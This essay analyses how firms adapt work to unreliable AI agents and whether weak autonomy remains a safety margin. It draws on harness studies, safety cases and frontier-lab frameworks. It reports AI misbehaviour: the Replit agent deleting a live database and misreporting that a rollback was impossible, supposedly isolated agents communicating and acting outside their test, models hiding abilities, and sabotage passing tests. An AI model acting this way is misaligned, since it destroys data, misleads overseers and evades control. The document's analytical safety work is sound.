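The shop should also sort the failures it finds by cause, as a rough test of Koopman's argument. The share of failures whose cause has appeared only once is a standard estimate of the chance that the next failure will have a new cause. If 300 of 380 failures have a cause seen only once, about four in five future failures will have causes new to the shop, so fixing the known causes won't help much. If only 10 do, fixing causes one at a time should work well.

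In a shadow run, the agent gets the same 900 cases as the staff and proposes a decision on each, but can't send money or messages. A third person settles any disagreement, since the clerk may be wrong. If the agent still fails on about 20% of these cases, the shop's improvement comes entirely from keeping the cases away from the agent. The estimate is imperfect for long conversations, because the agent sees the customer's answers to the clerk's questions and can't ask its own.

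The shop can also test its checkers by planting the agent's real mistakes from the shadow run in the work they review. This is a fairer test than using invented errors, which tend to be the ones the shop already knows to look for and so can make a check seem better than it is. If the checkers stop only half of the real mistakes instead of 80%, 19 of the 38 failures reach customers, not 8.

The shop can change the formats as Rabanser and colleagues did in their reliability study. They reordered data fields, changed how dates were written and renamed the inputs to tools, without changing what the data meant. They then divided the agent's accuracy after the change by its accuracy before. For a service with few failures, that ratio stays close to 1 even if failures rise sharply. If accuracy falls from 99.8% to 99.4%, the number of failures triples but the ratio is still 0.996, so the shop should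 compare failure counts. It should also run the changed data through the gate and the payment code, because a renamed field might stop the gate from counting parcels.

The shop can test a different mix of cases by replaying old requests with a larger share of difficult ones. It needs enough cases of each kind, because the average for last year's mix won't predict next year's failures.

None of these results stays valid indefinitely. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend retesting the affected parts whenever the model, a prompt, a tool or the workflow changes. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that any software update or change in the surroundings can invalidate earlier experience. The shop can keep a fixed set of a few hundred difficult cases to rerun after each change. Rerunning them will quickly reveal large problems, but detecting rare ones still requires the bigger samples.

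To find displaced failures, the shop should add up all the staff time behind each correct refund, including time spent handling refused cases, checking the agent's work, redoing what the checks reject and answering customers who write again. It should also count disputes that customers raise with their banks, and phone a sample of customers who stopped replying. Complaints and disputes should be counted per request, because ten complaints from 1,000 requests is a much higher rate than ten from 100,000. If wrong refunds halve but staff time per correct refund rises, the shop has moved some of the work to its clerks. If staff time and wrong refunds both fall but repeat contacts rise, the work has probably moved to customers.

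The last test is whether the redesigned work can withstand a surge of failures. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all stopped responding, Claude for nearly three hours and ChatGPT for just over two, according to Backspace Technologies' *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026). Backspace sells phone and internet services, so it has a reason to emphasise such failures. Still, a shop whose backup is another company's model could lose both on the same day. After the San Francisco blackout left Waymo's cars waiting for remote staff, Koopman and the engineer Missy Cummings called for extra permit requirements for large fleets, to ensure operators could handle failures on that scale (Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*).

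Suppose the shop receives 100 requests an hour, and its staff can handle 10 but normally get 9. If the agent stops for three hours, 300 requests arrive and staff complete 30. Once the agent restarts, staff can clear only one extra case an hour, so the remaining 270 would take them 270 working hours. If the shop's software can return waiting claims to the agent, it can take back about nine in ten, and most customers will have waited only a few hours. A drill would show whether the software can do this. The shop should run a second drill in which the agent works but the courier's tracking doesn't, because then the agent can't take the claims back and the shop will have to find more people or tell customers to wait.

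## Deciding when to keep, loosen or drop the restrictions

Suppose the shop has run these tests and knows how well its refund service works. A few months later, its supplier releases a better model. The new model may handle gift cards well, in which case the rule that sends those orders to a clerk costs £4 a case and prevents almost no mistakes. Or it may be as bad with gift cards as the old one, or break a workflow the shop had tuned to the old one. So the shop has to decide again with every release which restrictions it needs.

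### The argument that restrictions are temporary

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, gives the best-known reason to expect most restrictions to become unnecessary. He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computing power have worked best by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as if computing power were fixed, so they improve their systems by building in what people know about the problem. Before long, much more computing power becomes available, and simpler methods that can use it outperform those systems.

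A harness contains the same kind of built-in knowledge. A ten-step refund procedure records how a person would do the job, and a better model may do as well or better without it.

Anthropic's engineers have described harness parts that stopped being useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work early near the limit of its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, so the engineers made the harness periodically clear the window and pass notes to a fresh agent. Claude Opus 4.5 did not finish early, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight" for that model.

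In another post, an engineer at Anthropic describes a harness that builds whole applications from a short prompt. A planner wrote the specification, a generator built one feature at a time in "sprints", and an evaluator tested each sprint. With Opus 4.5, building a game this way cost over 20 times as much as using a single agent, but the single agent's game didn't respond to the player. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours without them.

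The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator built applications with fewer features. The engineer also kept the evaluator but moved it to the end of the build. In one run, which produced a music program in about 4 hours for $124, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record. The engineer concludes that an evaluator is worth paying for only when the model can't do the task reliably by itself. That is one person's judgement of a few builds, but it matches the arithmetic of checkpoints, which save less when the agent fails less often.

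In *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools*, Qu reports a larger cut at the web-hosting company Vercel, which has an internal agent that turns employees' questions into database queries. Qu's team replaced the agent's 17 specialised tools with two, one that runs ordinary commands on files and one that runs the query. On five test questions, correct answers rose from four to five, average time fell from 274.8 seconds to 77.4, and token use fell from about 102,000 to 61,000.

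The gain in speed is more convincing than the gain in accuracy, since an agent that is right 80% of the time would get all five right about a third of the time. ZenML points out in *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) that Vercel sells some of the products involved, and suspects that the model changed at the same time. The code Qu published names Opus 4.5 in both versions, which counts against that suspicion. Qu warns that the approach depends on well-documented data, and that with messy data it would only produce wrong queries faster.

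### Simple and elaborate harnesses compared

METR (2026) tested whether commercial harnesses, which AI companies tune for their own models, lengthen an agent's time horizon. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, which are random resamplings of the results, so the two were nearly tied. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's own harness in 14.5% of samples. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR's harness for GPT-5 was more complicated than Codex, since it generated several possible actions at each step and rated them, so the second comparison doesn't show that simpler harnesses are better. METR also notes that people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas its tests had no user.

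Newer models give a similar result. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of 53 programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded 75.5% of the time with a minimal harness. Both did slightly worse in their makers' own harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 73.6% of the time in Codex, and Opus 5 succeeded 69.8% of the time in Claude Code. With three runs per task, the differences are 3 and 9 runs out of 159.

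Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, compared agent setups more thoroughly on machine-learning competitions, holding the model, hardware and time equal. With GLM 5.2, a single agent session with a few basic tools won a medal in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of the elaborate harnesses. By far the largest improvement came from letting the model run code and read files itself instead of only writing text, and no further additions helped significantly. Model use cost $12.12 per run for the simple session and $1.95 for one of its rivals, though the hardware cost more than either.

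Harness developers may also add parts that don't help. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 successive releases of one programming harness with the same model. Brilliantov and colleagues report that the paper found no significant improvement.

Other experiments found that structure still matters a great deal. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026) had agents answer questions about software issues and proposed code changes. In the first test, an agent that queried a database got every answer right, while one that searched files with ordinary commands got 52.7% right, took nine times as long and cost over six times as much. Fixing slow commands and five errors in the answer key narrowed the gap. The most reliable agent had both tools and used the files to check its database results. Vercel's simplified agent also kept a tool for running queries, so the two accounts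 conflict less than their titles suggest.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before testing that stronger models would depend less on their harness, but the results for Claude Opus 4.7 went the other way. On harder questions, the choice among three harnesses moved its accuracy by 28 percentage points, compared with 6 for GPT-5.5. The 28-point gap falls to 14 if runs spoiled by a software fault are included. The simplest harness also had different web tools, and all the models ran with their reasoning mode off, so the result may not apply to ordinary use.

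A harness may help more when the task leaves more room for improvement. In *HarnessX* (2026), automatically revising the harness raised the score of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 53% to 97% on one set of household tasks. The same model gained only 1.1 points on a customer-service benchmark where it already scored 93.5%, while the larger GPT-5.4 gained 14.5 points on that benchmark. So with a new model, a restriction may become unnecessary for ordinary refunds but still help with split parcels.

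Nearly all of these experiments measure average success, so they say little about protections against rare failures, such as a spending cap.

### Restrictions that should survive a better model

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) separates harness parts that make up for a model's weaknesses, which tend to become unnecessary, from parts that organise the work, which may remain necessary. The shop also has restrictions that protect its customers and its money. Before testing anything, the shop should write down why each restriction exists.

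| Restriction | Why the shop has it | When a better model arrives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees one step at a time | The old model lost track of the procedure | Test without it |
| Gift-card orders go to a clerk | The old model got many of them wrong | Test, then widen in stages |
| A manager approves refunds over £50 | A large mistake costs more than a manager's time | Keep the approval, perhaps with a higher limit |
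| Code copies the card from the order | A dishonest customer could talk the agent into paying another card | Keep |
| The shop records the evidence for each decision | Customers and auditors can ask for reasons | Keep |
| The agent has no access to the backups | Nobody could undo their loss | Keep |

Even with a better model, some customers will still be dishonest, and the shop will still owe customers the same after a mistake. It will also still need to keep the order record the agent used, because it can't explain a refusal from March without it. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for that record. The Replit agent, for example, wrongly said that a rollback was impossible.

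The shop would never collect enough evidence to justify dropping a restriction that guards against irreversible harm. Suppose losing all its records would cost £500,000, and keeping the backups under a separate account costs £60 a year. The separate account is worth paying for unless the agent's chance of destroying all the records is below about 1 in 8,300 a year. By the rule of three, showing that the chance is that low would take about 25,000 years of operation without such a loss.

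Some restrictions become more important as models improve. An attacker could hide text in a file that persuades an agent to reveal a password. A common precaution is to limit what the password can be used for, but Anthropic points out that this assumes the model can't do much with limited access, an assumption that becomes less safe as Claude improves. Its service for running agents therefore keeps passwords outside the sandbox where Claude's code runs. A separate program makes the calls that need a password, so the agent never handles one. The service also keeps its event log outside the harness, so engineers can replace the harness without losing the log.

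Vercel made a similar distinction in practice. It removed most of its agent's tools, but says the simplified agent queries the data warehouse through a read-only schema. The agent has more freedom in how it finds an answer but still can't change the data.

### Why a redesigned organisation rarely goes back

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish AI that improves a single task from AI that is useful only when the surrounding system changes too. If the shop's agent only drafts emails for a clerk to send, the shop can drop the agent and have the clerk write the emails again, without changing anything else.

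The redesigned refund process is much harder to undo. Customers now choose a reason from a list, payments go out at six each evening, a small program reads the courier's page, and a few clerks handle only the exceptions. To return to the old process, the shop would have to hire clerks, train them and rewrite its forms at about the same time. Loosening the new process can also be hard, because several parts may have to change together. The shop can't bring back free-text emails until its gate, reports and refund tool can all work without the list of reasons.

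*The partial adoption trap* (2026) describes this coordination problem in health care. Tools that help one clinician with one task spread differently from systems meant to reorganise care, which hospitals often install without changing how they work. One doctor can't restructure appointments, because the booking system, the staff and the patients' routes through the clinic have to change together. This evidence is about organisations adopting a redesign, but it is reasonable to infer that reversing one is difficult for the same reason. Some early reversals do happen, as when Commonwealth Bank reversed its job cuts the month after announcing them.

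A firm can make later changes easier by keeping its restrictions separate. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models adoption as an investment decision in which modularity determines how much the firm's existing setup can benefit from improvements in future AI models. In its analysis, a small pilot is the better choice when large improvements are likely and modularity is low. When modularity is high, full deployment now is better, because the firm benefits today and still gains from later AI models. The numbers are illustrative, so a shop can't use them to decide when to deploy. But if the gift-card rule is a setting that staff can turn off, the shop can benefit from a better AI model without rebuilding the process.

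### How to loosen a restriction

The shop should change one thing at a time. If it installs the new model and drops the gift-card rule on the same day, it won't know which change caused any new failures. The engineer at Anthropic first made drastic cuts to the application-building harness, but then couldn't match its earlier results or tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better.

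In *SHARP*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a procedure to decide which parts of a harness to keep. They switched off one part at a time on a set of development tasks and measured the effect on success and token use. They then kept the parts that clearly mattered, removed the others in small groups, and tested each smaller harness on separate tasks. Removing 24 of the 27 parts in one harness raised success from 29.4% to 35.0%, but removing all 27 cut it to 14.4%. Some of the gain may be luck, because 35.0% was the best of several versions tested on the same tasks. Another harness, for answering questions about scientific papers, did best with every part in place.

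Testing parts one at a time can miss how they work together. If a clerk and a program both catch the same wrong payment, the shop can remove either without seeing a difference, but removing both lets the payment through. A part may also help only when combined with another. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a running ledger alone had no measurable effect on one small model's score, but raised it when the model also had a file of lessons from earlier runs. The shop therefore has to retest the remaining safeguards after each removal.

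Next, the shop reruns its old cases, including ones that the old model handled well. A rerun is needed even when only the harness has changed, because *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) found that adding to a harness can make an agent worse at tasks it could already do, by as much as 34.7%.

The shop also has to decide in advance what counts as passing. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. If it receives 300 gift-card orders a month, collecting them live would take ten months. The supplier may well release another model in that time, and the count starts again if the model changes. Replaying 3,000 old orders is much quicker, if the shop kept the records and knows the right answers.

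The count also restarts if the mix of cases changes. Suppose only 90 of the 3,000 orders came in several parcels. The failure rate on those orders could still be as high as about 3.3%, even though none of them failed. If they grew from 3% of the work to 30%, they alone could push the overall failure rate to about 1%, ten times the limit the shop thought it had established.

Repeating the test until the agent passes defeats the purpose of the test. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 cases has a 5% chance of handling 3,000 cases without a failure. If the shop makes ten small changes that don't help and runs a new 3,000-case test after each, the agent has about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

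The strict standard also rejects some good agents. An agent that fails once in 10,000 cases will fail the test about a quarter of the time. If the shop tests 4,750 cases and allows one failure, it can make the same claim about the failure rate, and this agent will pass 92% of the time. The shop must choose between the two rules before it sees any results. Where mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct, it can set a higher limit on the failure rate, which takes fewer cases to test.

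A replay can't show how customers will respond to the new agent, so the shop should widen its use in stages. The agent might first decide on new gift-card orders while a clerk still makes the payments. It could then pay refunds up to £20 by itself, and later up to £50. The shop should run the replay first because small stages usually miss rare faults.

So that it can reverse the change, the shop can turn the gift-card rule off without deleting it and keep the old model available for as long as its supplier offers it. It should also decide what will make it switch back, such as two wrong refunds in the first 1,000. If the shop keeps sending a random 5% of gift-card orders to clerks, they stay in practice and the shop can compare the agent's work with theirs.

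This is a lot of work, and an organization that does it for every restriction will leave some in place too long. Anthropic, which sells agents, has found that they often get less freedom than they can handle. It is sensible to start with the restriction that takes up the most staff time and prevents the least harm.

### Records earned under a restriction

The shop may loosen a restriction because of a good record that the restriction itself produced. Suppose a clerk checks every refund and catches 90% of the wrong ones, and 3,000 refunds go out without a mistake. This supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for the agent and clerk together, but the agent's own rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. If the shop then removes the clerk, failures could rise tenfold even if the agent stays the same. To avoid this, the shop has to count the mistakes the clerk stopped as well as those that got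 through.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* gives some direct evidence that a useful restriction can look useless. Removing the check at the end of a task did not hurt a small model's performance on the cases the researchers used for development. On new cases, however, its score fell by 0.077, and the share of tasks in which it delivered a result dropped from 88% to 73%. This was one check on one small model, and removing some other controls made no clear difference. Waymo's closed-lane incidents on freeways are a larger example of the same risk, because the cars' good record came from city streets.

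### Whether a working redesign delays better agents

A successful adaptation may also reduce the pressure to fix the agent. Once the gift-card rule works, few customers complain, and the shop has less reason to report the problem to its supplier or pay for a better model. *RRSI* (2026) notes that a good harness can recover much of a larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost, which gives a firm a reason to stay with a weak model.

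The evidence that this slows progress is much weaker than the evidence for the first risk. Models have improved quickly while firms kept their agents under tight restrictions. The Princeton study found that reliability improved less than accuracy. This would be consistent with firms tolerating unreliable agents, but reliability may also be harder to improve.

Adapting work to an unreliable model can also give developers a reason to improve the model. According to *RRSI*, the best harness is tied to a particular model, so developers have to redo much of the work with each release, and a more reliable model would spare them some of it. Building a harness can also show developers where the model is weak. The shop can help by sending its supplier the mistakes that its clerks catch, since customers won't see those mistakes and complain about them.

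## Judging whether weak autonomy is still a safety margin

An agent that loses its way on long jobs costs the shop money. In debates about AI safety, people sometimes count the same weakness as protection, because an agent that can't finish an unusual refund by itself presumably can't carry out a large crime by itself either. The argument goes like this:

1. To cause serious harm, an AI would have to work for a long time, reliably and without human supervision.
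2. Current agents can't work like that.
3. Nothing around the agent will make up for what it lacks.
4. So an agent's dangerous skills, such as skill at breaking into computers, matter less for now.

The third premise usually goes unstated, but the argument fails without it. Adaptation threatens this premise more directly than the others, because firms make weak agents useful by compensating for what they lack.

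### Inability arguments and autonomy thresholds

AI developers use a more careful version of this argument in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrate them with a person who might steal a diamond. We could believe the diamond is safe because that person is an infant who can't walk yet (inability), is in jail (control) or is someone who doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service vouches that it is safe (deference).

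To make an inability argument, a developer asks a red team, a group that thinks like an attacker, to list ways the AI or its users could cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, safe tests that any AI capable of carrying out those plans should pass. The developer trains the AI on these tasks before testing it, because otherwise it might fail for lack of a good prompt or hide what it can do. If it still fails, the developer concludes that it lacks the ability to cause the harm. This conclusion has to hold even if someone gets hold of the model and removes every restriction.

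Clymer and colleagues rate arguments from inability as practical and potentially strong, but expect them to stop working as AI improves. An AI that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability and that later ones mostly won't.

Developers have relied on weak autonomy as a safety margin. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI could make about why a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, won't cause severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) accepts that the first safety cases against sabotage by AI may rest heavily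 on the limits of what the models can do. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 gives limited reliability on complex tasks as one reason the model could not undermine the company's assessment of its alignment.

The companies' frameworks also set thresholds at which they promise stronger precautions. Several of these concern how much an AI can do by itself.

| Threshold | What would cross it | Agent alone, or with people? |
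|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-range autonomy | The model carries out a long series of actions, enough for a serious threat such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Alone |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant in 2024 | With people |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent exists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Either |
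| Google, research acceleration | Use of the model makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past | With people |
| Google, research automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Alone |
| Anthropic, automated research | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | Either |

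Google's thresholds come from its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A company that builds a good workflow around a weak agent could cross Google's acceleration threshold without making the agent any more autonomous. The same workflow could not cross OpenAI's long-range autonomy threshold, however much harm it made possible, because people would still be directing the agent. OpenAI calls long-range autonomy a "research category", meaning one it is still working out how to measure.

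### How much of the margin is left

These arguments rely on limits that are changing quickly. METR's 50% time horizon rose from 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, according to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI no longer relies on weak autonomy as a defence. It rates a model's ability as Critical if the model can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated that model one level lower, at High. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in its next model, Astra. On 3 September,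 eight weeks after the GPT-5.6 card, the system card for GPT-6 Astra confirmed that the model had reached that level, according to Park's *OpenAI's Astra System Card Confirms First Model to Reach Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*.

For this kind of harm, the claim that current agents can't do the work alone is out of date, at least for the strongest models. It may still hold for other kinds of harm and for cheaper models that more people can get.

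### When an unreliable agent is reliable enough

An agent too unreliable to handle refunds can still be dangerous. The shop needs nearly every refund to be right, but someone who wants to cause harm may need only one success. If failures have no consequences, an agent that usually fails may be good enough for them. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 independent attempts.

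This also limits what a failed test can prove. If an agent fails a proxy task 50 times out of 50, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6% by the rule of three, which is enough to matter to someone who can keep trying. But more attempts won't help if the agent fails for the same reason every time, so an evaluator has to look at why it failed as well as how often.

Some harms can happen without an agent working for long. The Replit agent deleted a live database during an ordinary programming job. An unreliable agent with broad access is more likely to do this than a reliable one, so weak autonomy adds to the risk of accidents.

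### What a test of the agent alone leaves out

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and is given a job that would take a person 100 hours. If the hazard is constant, the agent has about a 1 in 5,800 chance of finishing the job alone. An evaluator who tested only unaided work would conclude that the job was far beyond the agent's ability.

Now suppose someone splits the job into 25 four-hour pieces. The agent gets each piece right 71% of the time. The person checks every piece and sends the wrong ones back. The table shows how much of the person's time this takes if the checks are perfect.

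| Arrangement | Chance of finishing | Person's time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 1 in 5,800 | None |
| 25 pieces, 15 minutes to check each attempt | Near certain | 9 hours |
| The same, but half of the failing pieces fail every time, and the person does a piece by hand after two failures | Near certain | 25 hours |
| 25 pieces, 2 hours to check each attempt, failures independent | Near certain | 71 hours |
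| 25 pieces, no way to check them | 1 in 5,800 | None |

In the second row, the agent is as weak as before, but the job takes 9 hours of human work instead of 100. The last row is identical to the first because splitting the work does nothing by itself. The gain comes from the checks, and it mostly disappears when they are slow. Someone also has to plan the pieces, which could take longer than all the checking if nobody has done such a job before.

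OpenAI's engineers got a million lines of code out of Codex with an arrangement of this kind, though they built its surroundings over five months. Developers know that their tests can miss such gains. In its framework, OpenAI promises to test models with the best available scaffolds, or harnesses, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what people will get out of the model later. Clymer and colleagues note that a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffold for any given task. They recommend a margin of safety, which a developer can show by testing easier versions of the dangerous task. If the AI fails even those, a better scaffold probably won't make it dangerous. This precaution is sensible, but the table suggests that the margin has to be large, since 15-minute checks in that example turned a hopeless job into one that was nearly certain to succeed.

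People with harmful aims can also divide up work and supply the judgement that an AI lacks. In the campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), AI did most of the work and people made a few decisions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, explain why a pass-or-fail test of autonomy handles such cases badly. Some safety frameworks treat an AI's ability to earn its own money as a warning sign. An agent that can do this only after a user gives a single approval would not trigger the warning, but Feng and colleagues argue that its risks are similar to those of an agent that needs no approval. That seems right whenever a willing user is available, but if the worry is an agent acting against everyone's wishes, the need for approval is a real obstacle.

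### AI companies' own research

An AI company is the best place to adapt work to an agent because it owns the code and the computers, much of its work comes with automatic tests, and its staff want the agents to succeed. People fear that AI progress there will become so fast that nobody can check new models properly before the next ones arrive.

Agents already do a large share of this work. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges. OpenAI's estimate counts only the research assignments its agents finish without help, so it leaves out anything they contribute to the other assignments.

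The share of code that agents write overstates how much they speed up research. Suppose coding takes up 40% of the time in a research project, and agents write nearly all the code, making that part ten times as fast. The project then takes 64% as long, so it moves about 1.6 times as fast. People still have to choose the questions and interpret the results, and models were weaker at work that calls for judgement in METR's November tests. Making researchers faster also doesn't speed up progress in proportion. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's thresholds, the company thinks that making each researcher about four times as productive would not double the pace of progress, because of diminishing returns.

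Anthropic's own threshold is a doubling of that pace, sustained enough to suggest further acceleration. In August 2026, the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but, it believed, not yet twice as fast, according to a news item on Webull. It rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less sure of this than before because models had begun to score so high on its most concrete tests that the tests no longer registered improvements. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic had also raised its risk rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

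In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its earlier claim that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version of its case in response. The claim could still be true, but METR was not convinced even with access to unpublished material.

In its framework, Google expects any acceleration of research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows", not from the model alone. It treats this as a reason not to impose the most expensive security on the model file, since a thief would get the model without the workflow. This is reasonable because a working harness takes months to build, but the protection is temporary, since a thief with engineers and money could build another. If the acceleration does depend on workflows, a test of the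 model alone would understate what Google can do with it, which may be why Google plans to judge this threshold partly by how much faster its own research is going.

Weak autonomy therefore gives very little protection against AI companies accelerating their own work. Thresholds based on the pace of research are the right kind, because they count whatever people and agents achieve together. But it is hard to measure that pace and to decide who should measure it. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but nobody outside the company tested it for self-improvement.

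### What adaptation requires

The shop controlled everything that made the refund desk work: willing clerks, a known procedure, records for checking whether a refund was right, and an order system it could rebuild. People with harmful aims often lack several of these.

A target's defended systems are the clearest example. Nobody there will build the agent a convenient tool or write error messages that explain the next step, and the defenders may change the system as soon as they notice something odd. Suppose again that an agent succeeds on 5% of attempts, but each failure now has a one in ten chance of alerting a defender who shuts it out. Its chance of ever succeeding falls from 95% to about a third. If defenders detect half of the failures, it falls below 10%. An attacker can still adapt the work that happens elsewhere, so this protection covers only the stages that touch the target.

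Good checks are also hard to find. A programmer can run a test in seconds, but someone working on a harmful physical project may need expertise and equipment to tell whether an intermediate result is right. As the table showed, slow checks cancel most of the gain.

The people in the workflow can also refuse to work on a project or report it. This protection weakens as agents take over more of the work. Suppose a project needs 20 people, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. If agents reduce the team to two people, the chance falls to about 10%, even though the agents still can't finish the project alone. People who choose such a project are probably less likely to report it, and their decisions aren't independent, but a smaller team generally has fewer chances to leak. The number of people still needed is therefore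 a better measure of this protection than whether the agents are autonomous.

How much protection weak autonomy gives depends on the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Protection from weak autonomy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent accidentally destroys something it can access | None | One wrong action is enough |
| A novice gets help with a known biological or chemical weapon | Very little | The person acts, and the AI only has to give good advice |
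| A skilled group uses agents for most of a harmful project | Some | The group supplies judgement and checks, but needs willing members |
| An agent attacks a defended system almost alone | Little, for the strongest models | OpenAI has rated one of its models as capable of this |
| An agent secretly works against its developer for weeks | Some | Nobody knowingly helps it, but the workflow may |
| An AI company's research outpaces its safety checks | Very little | The company controls nearly everything that adaptation needs |

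OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons reflects the second row. It is based on how much a model helps a person with basic technical training, regardless of how autonomous the model is.

Secret sabotage is the hardest case to judge. A harness that saves an agent's notes and restarts it after a crash helps the agent pursue any goal for longer, including a harmful one. The harness checks work by testing it, and sabotage could pass every test. But a workflow that gives each small step to a fresh agent, as MAKER did with the Towers of Hanoi, makes a long secret plan hard to carry out because no agent sees more than one move. How a firm divides the work can therefore make it safer or more dangerous, so an evaluator has to examine the particular design.

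### Limits of ability and limits of permission

An agent may stop to ask a clerk because it can't do the next step, or because the shop doesn't allow it to continue. The log shows an agent that needed help in both cases, but only the first is evidence that the agent can't do the work.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. They describe five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs everything. At the next three, in ascending order, the user is a collaborator who shares the work, a consultant who gives advice, and an approver who only signs off on important actions or removes obstacles. At the highest, the user is an observer who can read the logs and press an emergency stop. A developer can put the same model at any of these levels, so a very capable agent has low autonomy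 if it must ask before every action, and a weak one can have high autonomy in a simple job.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such definitions, repeats this distinction but also records an older view that more capable AI makes higher levels of autonomy possible. The two views are compatible, because a more capable agent can do more work successfully on its own, but its owner still decides how much it is allowed to do.

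Limits of ability and limits of permission differ mainly in how long they last. A limit of ability lasts until somebody trains a better model or finds a better way to use the current one. A manager can remove a limit of permission in a day by changing a setting, and may want to when the queue of work is long. Much of the weak autonomy seen in practice may come from limits of permission, since Anthropic found that agents often get less freedom than they can handle. In a safety case, a limit of permission supports a control argument, so the developer has to show that the restriction works and will stay in place. Tests of ability can't show either.

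Restrictions can also fail while everyone believes they are in force. In August 2026, METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another and acted outside their test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to the incident by immediately pausing research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks.

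Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run that used tools. The wider monitoring it has since introduced uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, a substantial expense that gives the company a standing reason to cut back. OpenAI also announced that it would revise its framework. Limits on what an agent is permitted to do are still useful, because OpenAI could tighten them within days, which nobody can do with a model's abilities. But a claim that depends on these limits needs evidence that they are enforced.

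### What an evaluator should ask for

An evaluator who hears that an agent is too unreliable to be dangerous should first ask for a test of the agent and the workflow together. Feng and colleagues propose one such test, called an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a helper approves or rejects its actions. In later rounds the helper gives advice and then shares the work, until the agent reaches the target. The result is the least human involvement the agent needs to reach the target.

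The person helping the agent should resemble the person in the threat. If the concern is a skilled group, the helper should be an expert with time to build tools and split up the tasks. A novice would give a better idea of what novices could achieve. Feng and colleagues' levels are too coarse to be the only result reported, because they don't distinguish an approver who approves one action from one who approves a thousand.

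The evaluator therefore also needs to know the human hours per completed task, including hours spent on failed attempts. This is the figure that fell to 9 in the example of the 100-hour job. Time spent building the workflow counts too, but it matters less the more often the workflow can be reused. A harness that takes 500 hours to build isn't worth building for a single 100-hour job, but spread over 100 such jobs, it adds only 5 hours to each. A long build time therefore offers very little protection against repeated acts, though it offers some against a single act.

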